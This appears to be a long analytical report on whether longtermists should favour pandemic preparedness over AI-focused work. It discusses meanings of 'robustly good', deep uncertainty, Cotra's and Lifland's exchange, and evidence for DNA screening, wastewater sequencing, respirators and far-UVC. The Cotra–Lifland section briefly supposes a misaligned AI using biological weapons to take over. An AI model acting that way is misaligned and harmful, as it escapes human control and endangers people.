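# Pandemic preparedness and civilisational resilience compared with AI-focused work as ways to improve the long-term future

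## What is being compared, and what does "robustly good" mean?

Longtermists, who believe that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, have to decide where money and careers should go. This report compares two kinds of work they could support. The first is pandemic preparedness and civilisational resilience, which means taking measures in advance against fast-spreading disease and strengthening societies' capacity to keep working through a global disaster or recover from one. The second is AI-focused work, which includes technical research, policy and institution-building aimed at making advanced artificial intelligence go well. Some longtermists favour preparedness and resilience because they are more confident that this work helps, and they often call it "robustly good". People use that phrase in several senses, and an action can be robustly good in one sense but not in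 another.

### Longtermism and the kinds of catastrophe

The philosopher William MacAskill proposed the word "longtermism" in October 2017. He recounts in *'Longtermism'* that he first used it for the claim that the long-run effects of our actions matter more than anything else about them. He later called that claim "strong longtermism" and kept "longtermism" for the milder view that the long-term future is one key priority among others. Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025) also use the milder sense in *Essays on Longtermism*, with a timescale of thousands or even millions of years.

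The case for caring so much about the long-term future rests largely on how many people could live in it. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) define the far future as everything beyond roughly a century from now. If humanity stays on Earth and lasts about as long as a typical mammal species, they estimate around 10^14 (a hundred trillion) future lives. If biological humans settle the Milky Way, the estimate rises to 10^36. Both figures are rough, but even the lower one is more than ten thousand times the number of people alive today, so an event that prevented those lives would be a far greater loss than the deaths it caused directly.

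An existential catastrophe is an event that ends humanity or permanently destroys most of its potential. In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) sorts such events into extinction, unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, and unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation survives but permanently in a terrible form. A global catastrophe is a disaster that kills or harms a large share of humanity, whether or not humanity recovers. A pandemic that killed a third of the world's population, followed by two centuries of rebuilding, would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one. A worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow might be an existential catastrophe even if it killed relatively few people.

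United States law, as published by GovInfo, defines "existential risk" more narrowly, covering only outcomes that would result in human extinction and so excluding permanent tyranny and permanent collapse. In philosophy, Greaves's *Concepts of existential catastrophe* discusses whether the definition should be based on the loss of potential (roughly, what humanity could still achieve) or of expected value (roughly, what it can expect to achieve). The choice matters for resilience because a collapsed civilisation that could in principle rebuild, but almost certainly won't, still has its potential even though it has lost nearly all of its expected value.

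### The two families of work

Three examples illustrate preparedness and resilience work. A government can stockpile respirators, tight-fitting masks that filter particles out of the air, so that nurses and power-station staff can keep working through a severe airborne outbreak. Because respirators filter particles whatever pathogen they carry, they are a threat-agnostic measure, one that works without anyone knowing in advance which pathogen or disaster will come. Laboratories can sequence the genetic material in wastewater to look for an unfamiliar pathogen that is spreading, ideally before hospitals notice unusual patients. Researchers can work out how to feed people without sunlight, for instance on mushrooms or on sugar made from wood fibre, in case a nuclear war or a huge volcanic eruption darkens the sky for years and harvests fail.

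On the AI side, alignment researchers look for ways to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers or users intend. Model evaluations test a system for dangerous abilities or behaviour, usually before its release. AI regulation puts legal duties on developers, such as running these evaluations or reporting accidents.

The families overlap (an evaluation of whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon arguably belongs to both), but their typical projects differ enough to compare. The comparison can take two forms, which are easily confused. The first is whether a project is better than doing nothing. Greaves and MacAskill measure benefits this way, against a status quo in which the money is simply wasted. The second is whether the project is better than the other things the same money could buy. A respirator stockpile or a programme of model evaluations could easily pass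 the first test and still fail the second.

### Expected value, deep uncertainty and imprecise credence

The standard tool for such comparisons is expected value, the average value of an action's possible results, weighted by their probabilities. The formula is E = Σ p(s) × v(s), where p(s) is the probability that the world is in state s and v(s) is how good the action's result would be in that state.

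Suppose a foundation can fund either a dam repair or peace talks between two hostile states. The repair has a 90% chance of saving 1,000 lives and otherwise does nothing, so its expected value is 0.9 × 1,000 = 900 lives. The talks have a 2% chance of preventing a war that would kill 100,000 people and a 1% chance of provoking an equally deadly one, and otherwise change nothing. Their expected value is 2,000 − 1,000 = 1,000 lives, slightly higher than the repair's.

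Nobody has a long record of similar talks from which to estimate the 1% chance of provoking a war. If the true chance is above 1.1%, the repair is the better choice, and if it is above 2%, the talks do more harm than good. At that point the sign of the action (whether its overall effect is good or bad, regardless of size) has changed.

Analysts call the severe form of this problem deep uncertainty. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* applies the term where experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, how the system works, what probabilities to use, or how to value the outcomes. Any one of these is enough, and the peace talks plausibly involve all three. The DMDU Society, a professional association in this field, adds disagreement about which consequences to consider.

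In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) describe levels of uncertainty proposed by W. E. Walker and colleagues. At the shallowest level, people can describe their uncertainty with ordinary statistics. At a deeper level, they can list the possible outcomes but cannot put a probability on any of them. Deeper still, they lack a scientific basis even for the list, and at the deepest level they do not know what they do not know. Mogensen and Thorstad find it plausible that unawareness, the failure to conceive of some outcomes that matter, belongs to these deeper levels. A related worry is cluelessness, which means having no justified view on whether an action's total long-run effects are good or bad.

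Someone who doesn't want to invent a precise probability can use an imprecise credence, which is a degree of belief given as a range, such as 40% to 60%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) illustrates this with an urn of ninety marbles, of which thirty are red and the rest are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. The probability of drawing red is exactly 1/3, but the probability of drawing blue could be anything from 0 to 2/3, and many philosophers think that a person's credence in blue should be that whole range. Formally, a set of probability functions replaces the single one. The set is usually pictured as a committee whose members each hold one precise opinion.

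Each member then calculates their own expected value. If their estimates of the chance that the talks provoke a war range from 0.5% to 3%, and they agree on everything else, the most optimistic member values the talks at plus 1,500 lives and the most pessimistic at minus 1,000. This disagreement differs from a tie, which a small bonus would break. If the talks also saved ten lives for certain, the range would run from minus 990 to plus 1,510, and the committee would be as divided as before. By contrast, every member values the dam repair at 600 lives or more, even if their estimates of its chance of success range from 60% to 95%.

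### What people mean by "robust"

In the example, the dam repair is robustly good in the plainest sense, because it does no harm in any scenario. That standard is very demanding. Even seat belts don't meet it, since a belt will occasionally trap somebody in a burning car. People usually mean something weaker, that the expected value is positive on every probability assignment consistent with the evidence. The repair and seat belts both meet this weaker standard, but the talks meet neither.

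RAND researchers use "robust" in yet another sense. Around 2000 they developed Robust Decision Making, in which a computer simulates many possible futures and analysts see how each policy performs in all of them. Analysts often measure performance by regret, the gap between a policy's result and the result of the best policy available in that future. Mogensen and Thorstad report that the method's developers call a strategy robust if it has "small regret over a wide range of plausible futures", judged by different measures of value. They found no rule for how small the regret must be.

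A project that harms no one can still do very badly by RAND's standard of regret. In the future where the talks would have prevented the war, the dam repair saves 1,000 lives when the talks would have saved 100,000, a regret of 99,000. So a person who calls an option "robust" may mean that it is safe in itself, or that it never falls far behind the alternatives. Only the second is a claim about how the option compares with others. Whether a decision-maker should care about either property is a separate question about rules of choice.

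A policy is robust across models if it does well under different assumptions about cause and effect. Mogensen and Thorstad describe a study of climate policy in which David Robalino and Robert Lempert compared a carbon tax, a subsidy for energy-efficient technology and a combination of the two. Robalino and Lempert simulated an economy of varied households and firms, narrowed its uncertain parameters to plausible ranges and selected 1,611 combinations of values to represent possible futures. The combined policy could outperform the tax alone when agents had different preferences and, in addition, new technologies became cheaper with scale or people could learn about them by adopting them. In a more textbook economy, that advantage could disappear. As is typical of such studies, the result identifies the conditions under which a policy does well, but people still have to judge how seriously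 to take the other conditions. The study also varied parameters within a single simulated economy. A policy that does well throughout may still fail if the economy works in a way that the simulation left out, so agreement among several differently built models would be stronger evidence.

Robustness can also mean holding up across different moral views. Greaves and MacAskill, for example, claim that their case for strong longtermism survives changes in how much weight one gives to avoiding risk, helping the worse off, and bringing additional people into existence. Their claim is about a conclusion, but an action can be robust in the same way. Averting a deadly pandemic looks good both to someone who counts only the people alive today and to someone who counts all future generations, although they will disagree enormously about how good it is. But if the pandemic threatens extinction, someone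 who thinks that preventing suffering outweighs everything else, and who expects the far future to contain a great deal of it, may not even agree that averting the pandemic is good.

In a sense that covers these uses, an action is robustly good if it is good across the whole range of scenarios, models or values that one takes seriously. The range has to be limited because one can always imagine a future in which rescuing a drowning child leads to disaster, so nothing would be robustly good if every conceivable scenario counted. Two people can therefore agree about all the evidence and still disagree about whether a project is robustly good, because one of them takes more scenarios seriously. A claim that a project is robustly good is incomplete without the range of scenarios, models or values considered.

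### Hitting the target, and having the right target

A further distinction, between implementation robustness and outcome robustness, may be the most useful for the long-term future. *Outcome robustness and implementation robustness* (DiGiovanni, 2025) credits it to Anni Leskelä. Most projects try to affect the world by changing some target, such as the number of infections or the chance of extinction. Implementation robustness is confidence that the action moves its target in the intended direction, and outcome robustness is confidence that this change would make the future better.

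DiGiovanni's second condition for implementation is that the action must not have side effects that could outweigh the intended gain. In one of his examples, AI safety work might reduce the chance that AI disempowers humanity but raise the chance of extinction by another route, such as a war between great powers with new weapons. A preparedness project has to meet the same condition.

An action can have implementation robustness without outcome robustness. Suppose a refuge on a remote island has food, tools and seeds for a thousand people, engineers have tested it thoroughly, and its side effects are negligible. It would almost certainly raise the chance that some humans survive a catastrophe that kills everyone else, so its implementation is about as robust as one could hope. Whether it would make the future better depends on what the survivors' descendants do over the following thousands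 of years. They might build a flourishing civilisation, but if they built a cruel and permanent one, the refuge would have turned an extinction into an unrecoverable dystopia. Many people would think the good outcome more likely, perhaps rightly, but testing the refuge can't show whether they are right.

Conversely, nearly everyone would agree that lowering the chance of permanent worldwide tyranny would be an improvement, but hardly anyone can name an action that would reliably do so.

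How the two differ depends on which target is chosen. If the target of a respirator stockpile is the number of nurses who fall ill in the next pandemic, it is easy to accept that the stockpile has outcome robustness over those nurses' lifetimes. If the target is the chance that humanity goes extinct, the stockpile raises all the same questions as the island refuge. Someone who argues from the stockpile's clear near-term benefits to its long-term value has changed the target, and needs a further argument to connect the two targets.

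None of these senses of "robust" measures how much good a project does. A project that saves ten lives in every scenario and under every model, and is good on every moral view, is as robust as possible but still small. A project with a wide range of possible results, some of them bad, may matter far more. Whether a project is robustly good and whether it is important therefore need separate evidence.

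## What is the argument for preferring preparedness?

People who prefer preparedness and resilience to AI-focused work often concede that AI is the larger risk. Their case rests on sign instead of size. They are fairly sure that preparedness work helps, they are much less sure about a good deal of AI work, and they think this difference should count heavily when people know so little about the far future. Written out in full, the argument has six premises:

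1. People understand how preparedness measures work.
2. Many of the measures work against many different threats.
3. The measures help people who are alive now.
4. They seldom backfire.
5. Informed people disagree about the sign of much AI-focused work.
6. Under deep uncertainty, one should favour actions whose sign is stable, meaning that it stays the same across all the probabilities and models one takes seriously.

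### MacAskill's advice in 2022

The clearest statement of this reasoning is in the last chapter of William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022). According to Michael Plant (2023), in *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*, MacAskill accepts that we are "often in a position of deep uncertainty with respect to the future". Someone born in 1500 who wanted to improve our century would have had little idea where to begin. MacAskill therefore compares longtermism to an expedition into unknown country, whose members can't know what they will meet but can still make broadly useful preparations. In a summary of the book by the video series A Happier World, the travellers pack matches and a first-aid kit, choose routes that leave many paths open, and climb a hill now and then for a better view.

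Julian Baggini, reviewing the book for *Literary Review*, quotes the first of these recommendations as "take robustly good actions". Plant reports that MacAskill puts pandemic preparedness, climate change and the prevention of war among the areas where we can be confident about which outcomes are good. In the chapter's *End Notes*, MacAskill also points to ALLFED, which develops ways of producing food without sunlight. But he considers priorities unclear in the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches humans across most intellectual work), so he suggests building up the research field to learn more and act later.

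This advice does not rank preparedness above AI work. The two are compatible, and MacAskill recommends both. He has since moved his own work to what he calls "AGI Preparedness". The book's advice alone does not show that money should go to respirators instead of AI research. That conclusion needs something like the sixth premise.

The meaning of "robustly good" also varies here. Baggini explains it as "incontrovertibly beneficial", which is close to the strict standard that even seat belts fail. The matches example suggests it means useful in many situations. Plant's summary is about knowing which outcomes are good, but that hardly separates pandemics from AI, since almost everyone would also think it good if advanced AI did not disempower humanity. In the AI case, people lack confidence about which actions would lead to that outcome. So the contrast is mostly in implementation robustness.

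### What each premise would need

Understanding a mechanism means being able to check the steps between an action and its result. MacAskill's endnotes contain a good example from another field. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published work linking CFCs, a family of industrial gases, to damage to the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that restricts such gases, came into force in 1989. The ozone hole stabilised in the 1990s and began to shrink around 2005. Scientists could check whether the treaty was working by measuring the gases and then the ozone. Pandemic measures allow similar checks up to a point. Engineers can test how well a respirator filters air, and hospitals can count how many of the staff who wear one fall ill, but nobody can count the extinctions such measures prevent. The long-term argument also requires the measures to keep working in a catastrophe far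 worse than any on record, when factories may have closed and frightened staff may have stopped coming to work.

Protection against many threats is valuable only if it covers the ones that matter most. A measure could work against a hundred ordinary outbreaks and still fail against the one that threatens civilisation. Respirators, for example, don't protect against contaminated food or a failed harvest. The premise that preparedness offers broad protection is therefore easier to defend for a portfolio of measures than for any single one.

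The benefits to people alive now are probably the least disputed part of the argument. A Happier World notes that extinction risks are frightening even to someone who ignores the trillions of people who might live later. A respirator stockpile could therefore be worth its cost even if its effects on the far future were unknown. But longtermists can't decide on the basis of these benefits, because they believe the long-run effects matter far more. The benefits don't establish whether the overall effect is good or bad, just as the ten certain lives didn't for the peace talks.

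The present benefits of preparedness also make it more likely that someone else will fund it. MacAskill's framework for comparing actions considers their contingency, which depends on whether the same thing would have happened anyway, and how soon. If pandemic preparedness is plainly in the interest of today's voters, governments have their own reasons to fund it, and a philanthropist's money may only make it happen sooner. Plant's related complaint is that people already have reason to care about pandemics, wars and AGI. If longtermists stick to actions that seem robustly good now, he finds it hard to see how their priorities would differ much from anyone else's.

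How often a measure backfires matters less than the premise suggests, because severity counts too. If a policy does the same modest amount of good on forty-nine occasions out of fifty and causes harm on the fiftieth, it is bad on average when that harm is more than forty-nine times as large as the typical benefit. There is at least one worrying precedent. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* notes that MacAskill partly plays down biological weapons on purpose, because al-Qaeda apparently started a weapons programme after reading alarmed articles in the Western press. Supporting the premise therefore requires an estimate of how bad the rare failures could be.

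The fifth premise requires that one well-informed person expects an AI project to do good while another expects the same project to do harm, and that neither has made an obvious mistake. Ordinary disagreement about AI doesn't establish this. In his endnotes MacAskill cites a 2021 survey by Clarke and colleagues, who asked AI researchers to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to estimate the probability of each of six scenarios. Two researchers could give very different answers and still agree that a particular alignment project would help. The premise also covers only "much" AI-focused work. If well-informed people would agree that some AI projects do good, the argument supports those projects for the same reason that it supports respirators, and it counts only against certain other kinds of AI work.

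The argument depends most on its sixth premise, which is also the least widely accepted. Many people find it natural to avoid an action that might do more harm than good, but it is hard to turn this into a rule. *Maximal Cluelessness*, by the philosopher Andreas Mogensen, concludes that we lack a compelling decision theory that is compatible with longtermism and also reflects how deep our uncertainty is. One rule he discusses, maximality, permits any option unless some alternative is better on every probability assignment in the range. In the earlier example, it permits both the dam repair and the peace talks, because the most optimistic committee member prefers the talks and the most pessimistic prefers the repair. Someone could therefore accept everything the argument claims about preparedness and AI, adopt a respectable rule for deep uncertainty such as maximality, and still be free to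 choose the AI project.

A weaker premise would treat a stable sign as a tie-breaker, or as one consideration to weigh against scale. This is easier to believe, but it no longer supports choosing preparedness when AI work looks ten or twenty times as valuable in expectation. Defenders of the argument need to say how much expected value they would give up for a stable sign, but they rarely do.

The list also leaves out outcome robustness. As with the island refuge, the long-term argument needs the further premise that humanity's survival is good for the far future. MacAskill argues for this elsewhere in the book, but Plant describes his conclusion that the future is bright as speculative. If whether preparedness does good or harm in the long term depends on that conclusion, its value is less certain than it looks from examples like respirators.

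### Cotra's recommendation and Lifland's reply

Ajeya Cotra (October 2025), who worked on AI, made a different case for moving towards preparedness in *Ajeya's Quick takes*. She addressed generalists in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the best ways to help others. By generalists she meant people good at operations, writing or conceptual research. She wrote that a number of them should probably leave AI safety and policy for biosecurity, which is work against dangerous biological agents, whether natural or deliberate. She held this view even though she put existential risk from AI at about 20–30% and from biology at about 1–3%.

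Her main reasons were that biosecurity was much more neglected and had plenty of straightforward work that could greatly reduce the problem. She mentioned pathogen detection, stockpiles of protective equipment and sterilisation technology, and said such tasks were much harder to find in AI, especially outside technical safety research. She thought the move should appeal particularly to engineers and physical scientists, to people who like technical problems with strong feedback but aren't suited to machine-learning research, and to anyone dissatisfied with how unclear it is how AI work is supposed to achieve its goals. She added that biology was not her field and that she was partly deferring to others on the size of the risk.

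Cotra's figures make the risk from AI about 7 to 30 times as large as the biological risk (20 ÷ 3 at the low end, 30 ÷ 1 at the high end). Suppose one more person working on AI would remove a fraction *a* of the AI risk, and the same person in biosecurity would remove a fraction *b* of the biological risk. Moving from AI to biosecurity averts more existential risk only if *b*/*a* is larger than the ratio of the AI risk to the biological risk. With 25% for AI and 2% for biology, that ratio is 12.5, so a person who could remove 1 part in 100,000 of the AI risk would have to remove more than 12.5 parts in 100,000 of the biological risk. Cotra did not estimate these fractions. A gap of that size is plausible in a field with few workers and obvious unfinished jobs, but it would narrow as more people joined, and her advice was explicitly about the next few people to move.

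Most of Cotra's case is an ordinary expected-value argument, which could succeed even if having a stable sign doesn't matter in itself. Only her remark that murky theories of change make it hard to feel good about whether one's work is "net positive" comes close to the fifth premise. Her case would weaken if biosecurity filled up with capable people, but the argument from robustness would not be affected.

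Eli Lifland, an AI forecaster, questioned the comparison, asking whether the 1–3% included biological catastrophes that AI helps to cause and whether it allowed for how soon superintelligence might arrive. He also pointed out that percentages of existential risk omit much of what is at stake with AI, such as how good the future could be if it goes well, the risk of suffering on a vast scale, and possibly AI-enabled coups. More generally, he favoured working on whatever will do most to determine the future once someone develops it, particularly if that could happen soon.

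Cotra replied that, as far as she knew, the biological figure included people using AI to design or release a pathogen, but excluded a misaligned AI using biological weapons to take over. Since biological defences would also help against such an AI, she thought the comparison slightly favoured AI, if anything. The colleague who supplied most of her figures expected superintelligence fairly soon and had taken that into account. She agreed that people who were moved by Lifland's wider considerations and suited to working on them had a much stronger reason to stay in AI. But she thought the great majority of generalists in AI worked on takeover and more mundane misuse, where comparing the risks directly was fair. In the same discussion, the philosopher David Thorstad doubted that there was much evidence for existential risk from biology.

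Lifland's heuristic is persuasive about AI's importance, which Cotra had already granted, but it doesn't show whether a particular generalist's work would steer AI in a better direction. If the generalist truly can't tell, AI's influence on everything afterwards increases the harm of pushing the wrong way as much as the benefit of pushing the right way. If they have even a modest reason to think they would help, that influence becomes a strong argument for staying in AI work.

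### The track record

Longtermists sometimes also appeal to their record, because they warned about pandemics before COVID-19. The podcaster Tim Ferriss recalls that pathogens were the main highlight when he and MacAskill discussed existential risk in 2015. The Sunday Post's *How to build a better world* reports that at a 2017 dinner with Nicola Sturgeon, then Scotland's first minister, someone asked MacAskill to pitch her one policy. He told her to prepare for a pandemic, and the other guests smiled and changed the subject. In the book, he adds that Open Philanthropy, a large longtermist funder, was one of the world's few funders of pandemic preparedness before COVID-19, having made its first grant in 2015 and given more than $100 million since.

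Joshua Stein, who has postgraduate training in global public health and reviewed the book for the *Journal of Markets & Morality*, calls this wrong in several ways. Public-health scholars had treated a severe respiratory pandemic as a major global threat since the mid-1990s. President Clinton expanded work on defence against biological weapons in 1998, and in November 2005 President Bush set out $7 billion for pandemic preparedness, seventy times the sum MacAskill cites. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine development, began in 2017 with $460 million and a design three established researchers had drawn up two years earlier. Stein writes that by 2015 the prospect of a global pandemic was common knowledge among specialists and major political leaders.

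Longtermists' warnings about pandemics were accurate, but given Stein's history, they deserve little credit for foresight. Even an original forecast would be little evidence for the six premises, because someone can predict a pandemic correctly without knowing which measures would stop one. It also couldn't favour preparedness over AI work, because longtermists have warned about AI too. If being right about pandemics is a reason to trust them, it is also some reason to trust their warnings about AI.

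The same history complicates Cotra's claim of neglect, because one president proposed spending $7 billion on the field. Very little of such money may reach the worst-case measures she has in mind, however. Judging whether those measures are neglected would require a figure for current spending on them, which neither Stein's totals nor Cotra's post provides.

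## What does pandemic preparedness do, and how well does it work?

Preparedness measures act at different stages of an outbreak. Some make it harder for anyone to start one, some detect it sooner, some keep people from inhaling the pathogen, and some help the body resist it. The evidence is much stronger for some measures than for others, so the claim that people understand how they work needs to be checked separately for each one.

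*The four pillars* (Snyder-Beattie, October 2025) describes how several of these measures might fit together as a backup if prevention fails. The plan combines protective equipment, pathogen-free buildings ("biohardening"), early detection, and vaccines and drugs developed once the threat is known. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who ran the biosecurity programme at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) when he wrote it, thinks the first three might achieve widespread protection by the end of 2027 for less than $1 billion. According to 80,000 Hours, which interviewed him, his team believes the plan could reduce the worst biological risks by at least half. These are the team's own estimates, not trial results.

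### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Biologists routinely buy custom DNA from suppliers, who build it from a genetic sequence the customer sends. This speeds up medical research, but it could also give someone the genetic material of a dangerous virus without a natural sample. Jason Gammack's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* describes how companies like his try to prevent that. They compare each order with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If an order matches, they investigate the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA.

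The fullest case for screening comes from an advocate, the think tank IFP. Its strategy *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026) reports that about 70% of the roughly 200 suppliers of gene-length DNA are in the United States, China and the European Union, so a few governments could cover most of the market. In its model of an attacker who looks for a supplier that won't check, screening had almost no security benefit when few suppliers did it, but the benefit rose quickly once coverage passed 50–60%. The strategy proposes that by 2030 more than 80% of suppliers should screen, and that 90% should recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests.

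If an order went to a random supplier, screening that met those targets would stop it about 72% of the time (0.8 × 0.9). The rest of the protection must come from attackers' fear that an order will lead the police to them. IFP compares this with LoJack, a hidden tracking device that reduced car theft in American cities even though fewer than 2% of cars carried it. The comparison makes deterrence plausible, but it is hard to reconcile with the model, in which 2% coverage would be almost worthless.

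Checking sequences costs little, and free tools exist. Checking customers costs more, although one study that IFP cites found that AI assistance reduced the cost from $14.04 to $1.18 per customer. IFP also cites an estimate by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and RAND Europe that mandatory screening in the UK would return £3.50 for every £1 spent. This ratio depends on how likely an attack is and how often screening would stop it, and there is no track record for estimating either. IFP knows of no case of anyone using synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon. There is better evidence about weaknesses in current screening. A 2025 study suggested that many suppliers shipped potentially dangerous sequences without adequate checks. Experts disputed its methods, but IFP says that several unpublished studies support the general finding.

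Screening is only partly threat-agnostic, because most systems look for a resemblance to known threats. Gammack warns that AI-designed sequences may make it less reliable. Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, add that new laboratory techniques mean checking only gene-length orders is no longer enough. They work at Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder that champions screening, and they expect better tools to close these gaps. But they accept that screening could become "less robust than we previously hoped", and say they would give it lower priority if that happened.

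### Detecting an outbreak early

Ordinary tests look for a pathogen chosen in advance. Metagenomic sequencing reads the genetic material of everything in a sample, so in principle it can reveal a pathogen nobody was looking for. Wastewater is a convenient sample because it covers a whole community, including people who never see a doctor.

The largest American effort is CASPER, a network of research groups. *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the USA* (2026) describes a release of 1,206 samples that the network collected from 27 sites between December 2023 and December 2025. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in the network, says in *Scaling a robust approach to pathogen early warning* that it typically reads about a billion pairs of genetic fragments per sample. Its software flags known pathogens of concern, and SecureBio also searches the data for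 signs of genetic engineering.

Most of the genetic material sequenced from wastewater is irrelevant to detecting human viruses. The review *Sequencing the wastewater virome* cites a 2023 study by Child and colleagues, who could assign fewer than 0.6% of their fragments to viruses even after filtering out solids and bacteria. Most detectable viruses in sewage infect bacteria or plants. Finding a rare human virus therefore takes a great deal of sequencing, and recognising one that doesn't resemble any known virus is even harder.

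Lungfish (2026), a team that shares wastewater data with American health departments, reports that it found measles in two states before the authorities there knew of any cases, which gave officials time to encourage vaccination. This shows that wastewater monitoring can detect a familiar virus before clinics do, but not that it would recognise a new pathogen in time.

Speed matters because outbreaks can grow exponentially. Snyder-Beattie's target is to recognise any new pathogen at least a month before most of the world would have caught it. He proposes detecting it when about 0.1% of the population has been infected, because if infections double every three days, that share would reach about 51% in 27 days. Even 0.1% is some 8 million people worldwide. At the same growth rate, infections would increase sixteenfold while a laboratory took 12 days to turn a sample into a warning. SecureBio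 reports in *Building a three day early warning* that it has shown that pathogen-agnostic detection works, but not yet that it can work fast enough to give meaningful protection. The OpenAI Foundation is now paying for a year's work on speed.

Snyder-Beattie thinks initial programmes could meet his target for under about $100 million a year. IFP's *Scaling Pathogen Detection with Metagenomics* proposes spending up to that much on a federal system in the United States alone. Warnings only help if people act on them. Chinese scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, but many Western governments did not take strong measures until March.

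### Respirators

Snyder-Beattie concentrates on breathing because he considers it the hardest route of infection to block, since people can sterilise water and surfaces but have to keep breathing. He favours elastomeric respirators, which are reusable rubber-like masks with replaceable filters. They typically have a protection factor above 100, meaning that less than 1% of the particles outside reach the wearer. They cost less than $50, work for six months without a change of filters and keep for more than ten years in storage. A disposable N95 respirator costs about a dollar or less but has a protection factor of about 10 to 100. Powered respirators reach about 10,000 but cost $600 or more.

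The benefit multiplies if the mask also filters the air its wearer breathes out. When two people talking both wear one with a protection factor of 100, exposure falls to 1/100 × 1/100, or one ten-thousandth. Snyder-Beattie thinks this might be enough to stop transmission between people even under worst-case assumptions.

The main uncertainty is how people would use respirators. Someone who wears one with a protection factor of 100 for 90% of their exposure, and takes it off for the rest, still breathes in about 11% of the particles (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1), so the effective protection factor is about 9. Snyder-Beattie replies that people would be highly motivated if infection meant certain death. That is reasonable, but they would still need clean places to eat and sleep.

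Trials during COVID-19 found that masks and respirators had much smaller effects in everyday use than filter tests would suggest. *Medical Masks Versus N95 Respirators for Preventing COVID-19 Among Health Care Workers* (Loeb et al., 2022) reports a trial that randomly assigned about 1,000 staff at 29 facilities to wear medical masks or N95s. Infections occurred in 10.5% of the medical-mask group and 9.3% of the N95 group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Staff could also catch the virus outside work, where the trial did not control what they wore. *Impact of community masking on COVID-19* (Abaluck et al., 2022) found that promoting masks in a trial across 600 villages in Bangladesh raised proper mask-wearing from 13% to 42% and reduced confirmed symptomatic infections by about 9%. Neither trial tested elastomeric respirators or a disease that kills most of the people it infects.

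A respirator stockpile doesn't need to cover everyone. Snyder-Beattie cites estimates that protecting 12 to 45 million American workers would probably keep power, water and hospitals running while others stayed at home. Forty million respirators at $50 each would cost $2 billion. His own target for the United States is 30 million for less than $500 million, which requires a price below $17 each. Some overseas manufacturers already claim prices under $5, so this may be achievable, but the billion-dollar budget for the whole plan depends on getting a price that low.

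### Cleaning indoor air

Ventilation and air filters remove particles from a room even when nobody knows an infected person is there, without relying on people to remember masks. The evidence from real buildings is encouraging but mostly observational. In *Increasing ventilation reduces SARS-CoV-2 airborne transmission in schools* (2022), Buonanno and colleagues compared more than 10,000 Italian classrooms and found that the risk of infection was at least 74% lower in the 316 with mechanical ventilation. The ventilation wasn't assigned at random, so those schools may have differed in other ways.

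Far-UVC is short-wavelength ultraviolet light that inactivates microbes but barely penetrates human skin and eyes. Eadie and colleagues (2022), in *Far-UVC (222 nm) efficiently inactivates an airborne pathogen in a room-sized chamber*, released a bacterium continuously into a test room. The lamps reduced the amount in the air by about 98%, equivalent to 184 additional air changes per hour, which is far more than ordinary ventilation provides. The reduction in infections could be smaller, because people also infect each other at close range and in rooms without lamps. The lamps also produce some ozone, a lung irritant, so long-term safety depends partly on ventilation.

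A trial of older ultraviolet technology gives some reason for caution. Shoubridge and colleagues (2025), in *Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care for Older Adults*, tested it in four Australian care homes. The main analysis found no statistically clear reduction in infections, although a second analysis suggested a fall of about 12%. Far-UVC most needs trials that measure illness as well as microbes in the air.

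Snyder-Beattie wants buildings to protect people from a much worse threat, mirror bacteria, which are hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules. Immune systems might fail to recognise them, and if they persisted in soil and dust, avoiding sick people would not be enough. He wants a randomly selected group to be able to retrofit a building within two weeks, using existing or stockpiled materials, so that it keeps out 99.9% to 99.999% of pathogens. He estimates that developing the instructions would cost $5–10 million a year. Candidate methods include improvised filters and triethylene glycol, a vapour that seems to kill airborne microbes and to be safe to breathe. He calls the do-it-yourself version speculative and says the next step is to test whether it works at all.

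### How the layers combine

None of these barriers has to be perfect, because their effects can multiply. Suppose each infected person infects three others on average, and each barrier prevents 30% of the transmission that the other barriers let through. With n barriers, each infected person infects an average of R = 3 × 0.7ⁿ others. The outbreak grows if R is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1.

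| Layers | People each case infects (R) | New cases in the fifth generation, starting from 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 243,000 |
| 1 | 2.10 | 40,800 |
| 2 | 1.47 | 6,900 |
| 3 | 1.03 | 1,150 |
| 4 | 0.72 | 190 |

Adding the fourth layer ends an outbreak that would otherwise continue at a low level, even though this layer is no more effective than the others. This is a strong argument for combining mediocre measures, and it means that a modest effect in a trial doesn't necessarily count against a measure.

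The calculation assumes the layers are independent, so that each prevents 30% of the remaining transmission, but often they won't be. If half of transmission happens at home, and every layer operates only in workplaces and public buildings, R can't fall below 1.5 however many layers there are. The same problem arises when people who refuse masks also refuse vaccines. A more contagious disease also needs more layers. If each case infected six others, five layers would leave R at 1.01, and the outbreak would shrink only with a sixth.

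Screening and detection don't fit into this table. Screening makes an outbreak less likely to begin, and detection determines how early people put the other layers in place.

### Vaccines and drugs

Vaccines have by far the strongest evidence of any measure in the chain. Britain authorised the first fully tested COVID-19 vaccine on 2 December 2020, less than eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome. *Safety and Efficacy of the BNT162b2 mRNA Covid-19 Vaccine* (Polack et al., 2020) reported a trial with about 43,000 participants. Eight people in the vaccinated group and 162 in the placebo group developed COVID-19, which gives an efficacy of 95%.

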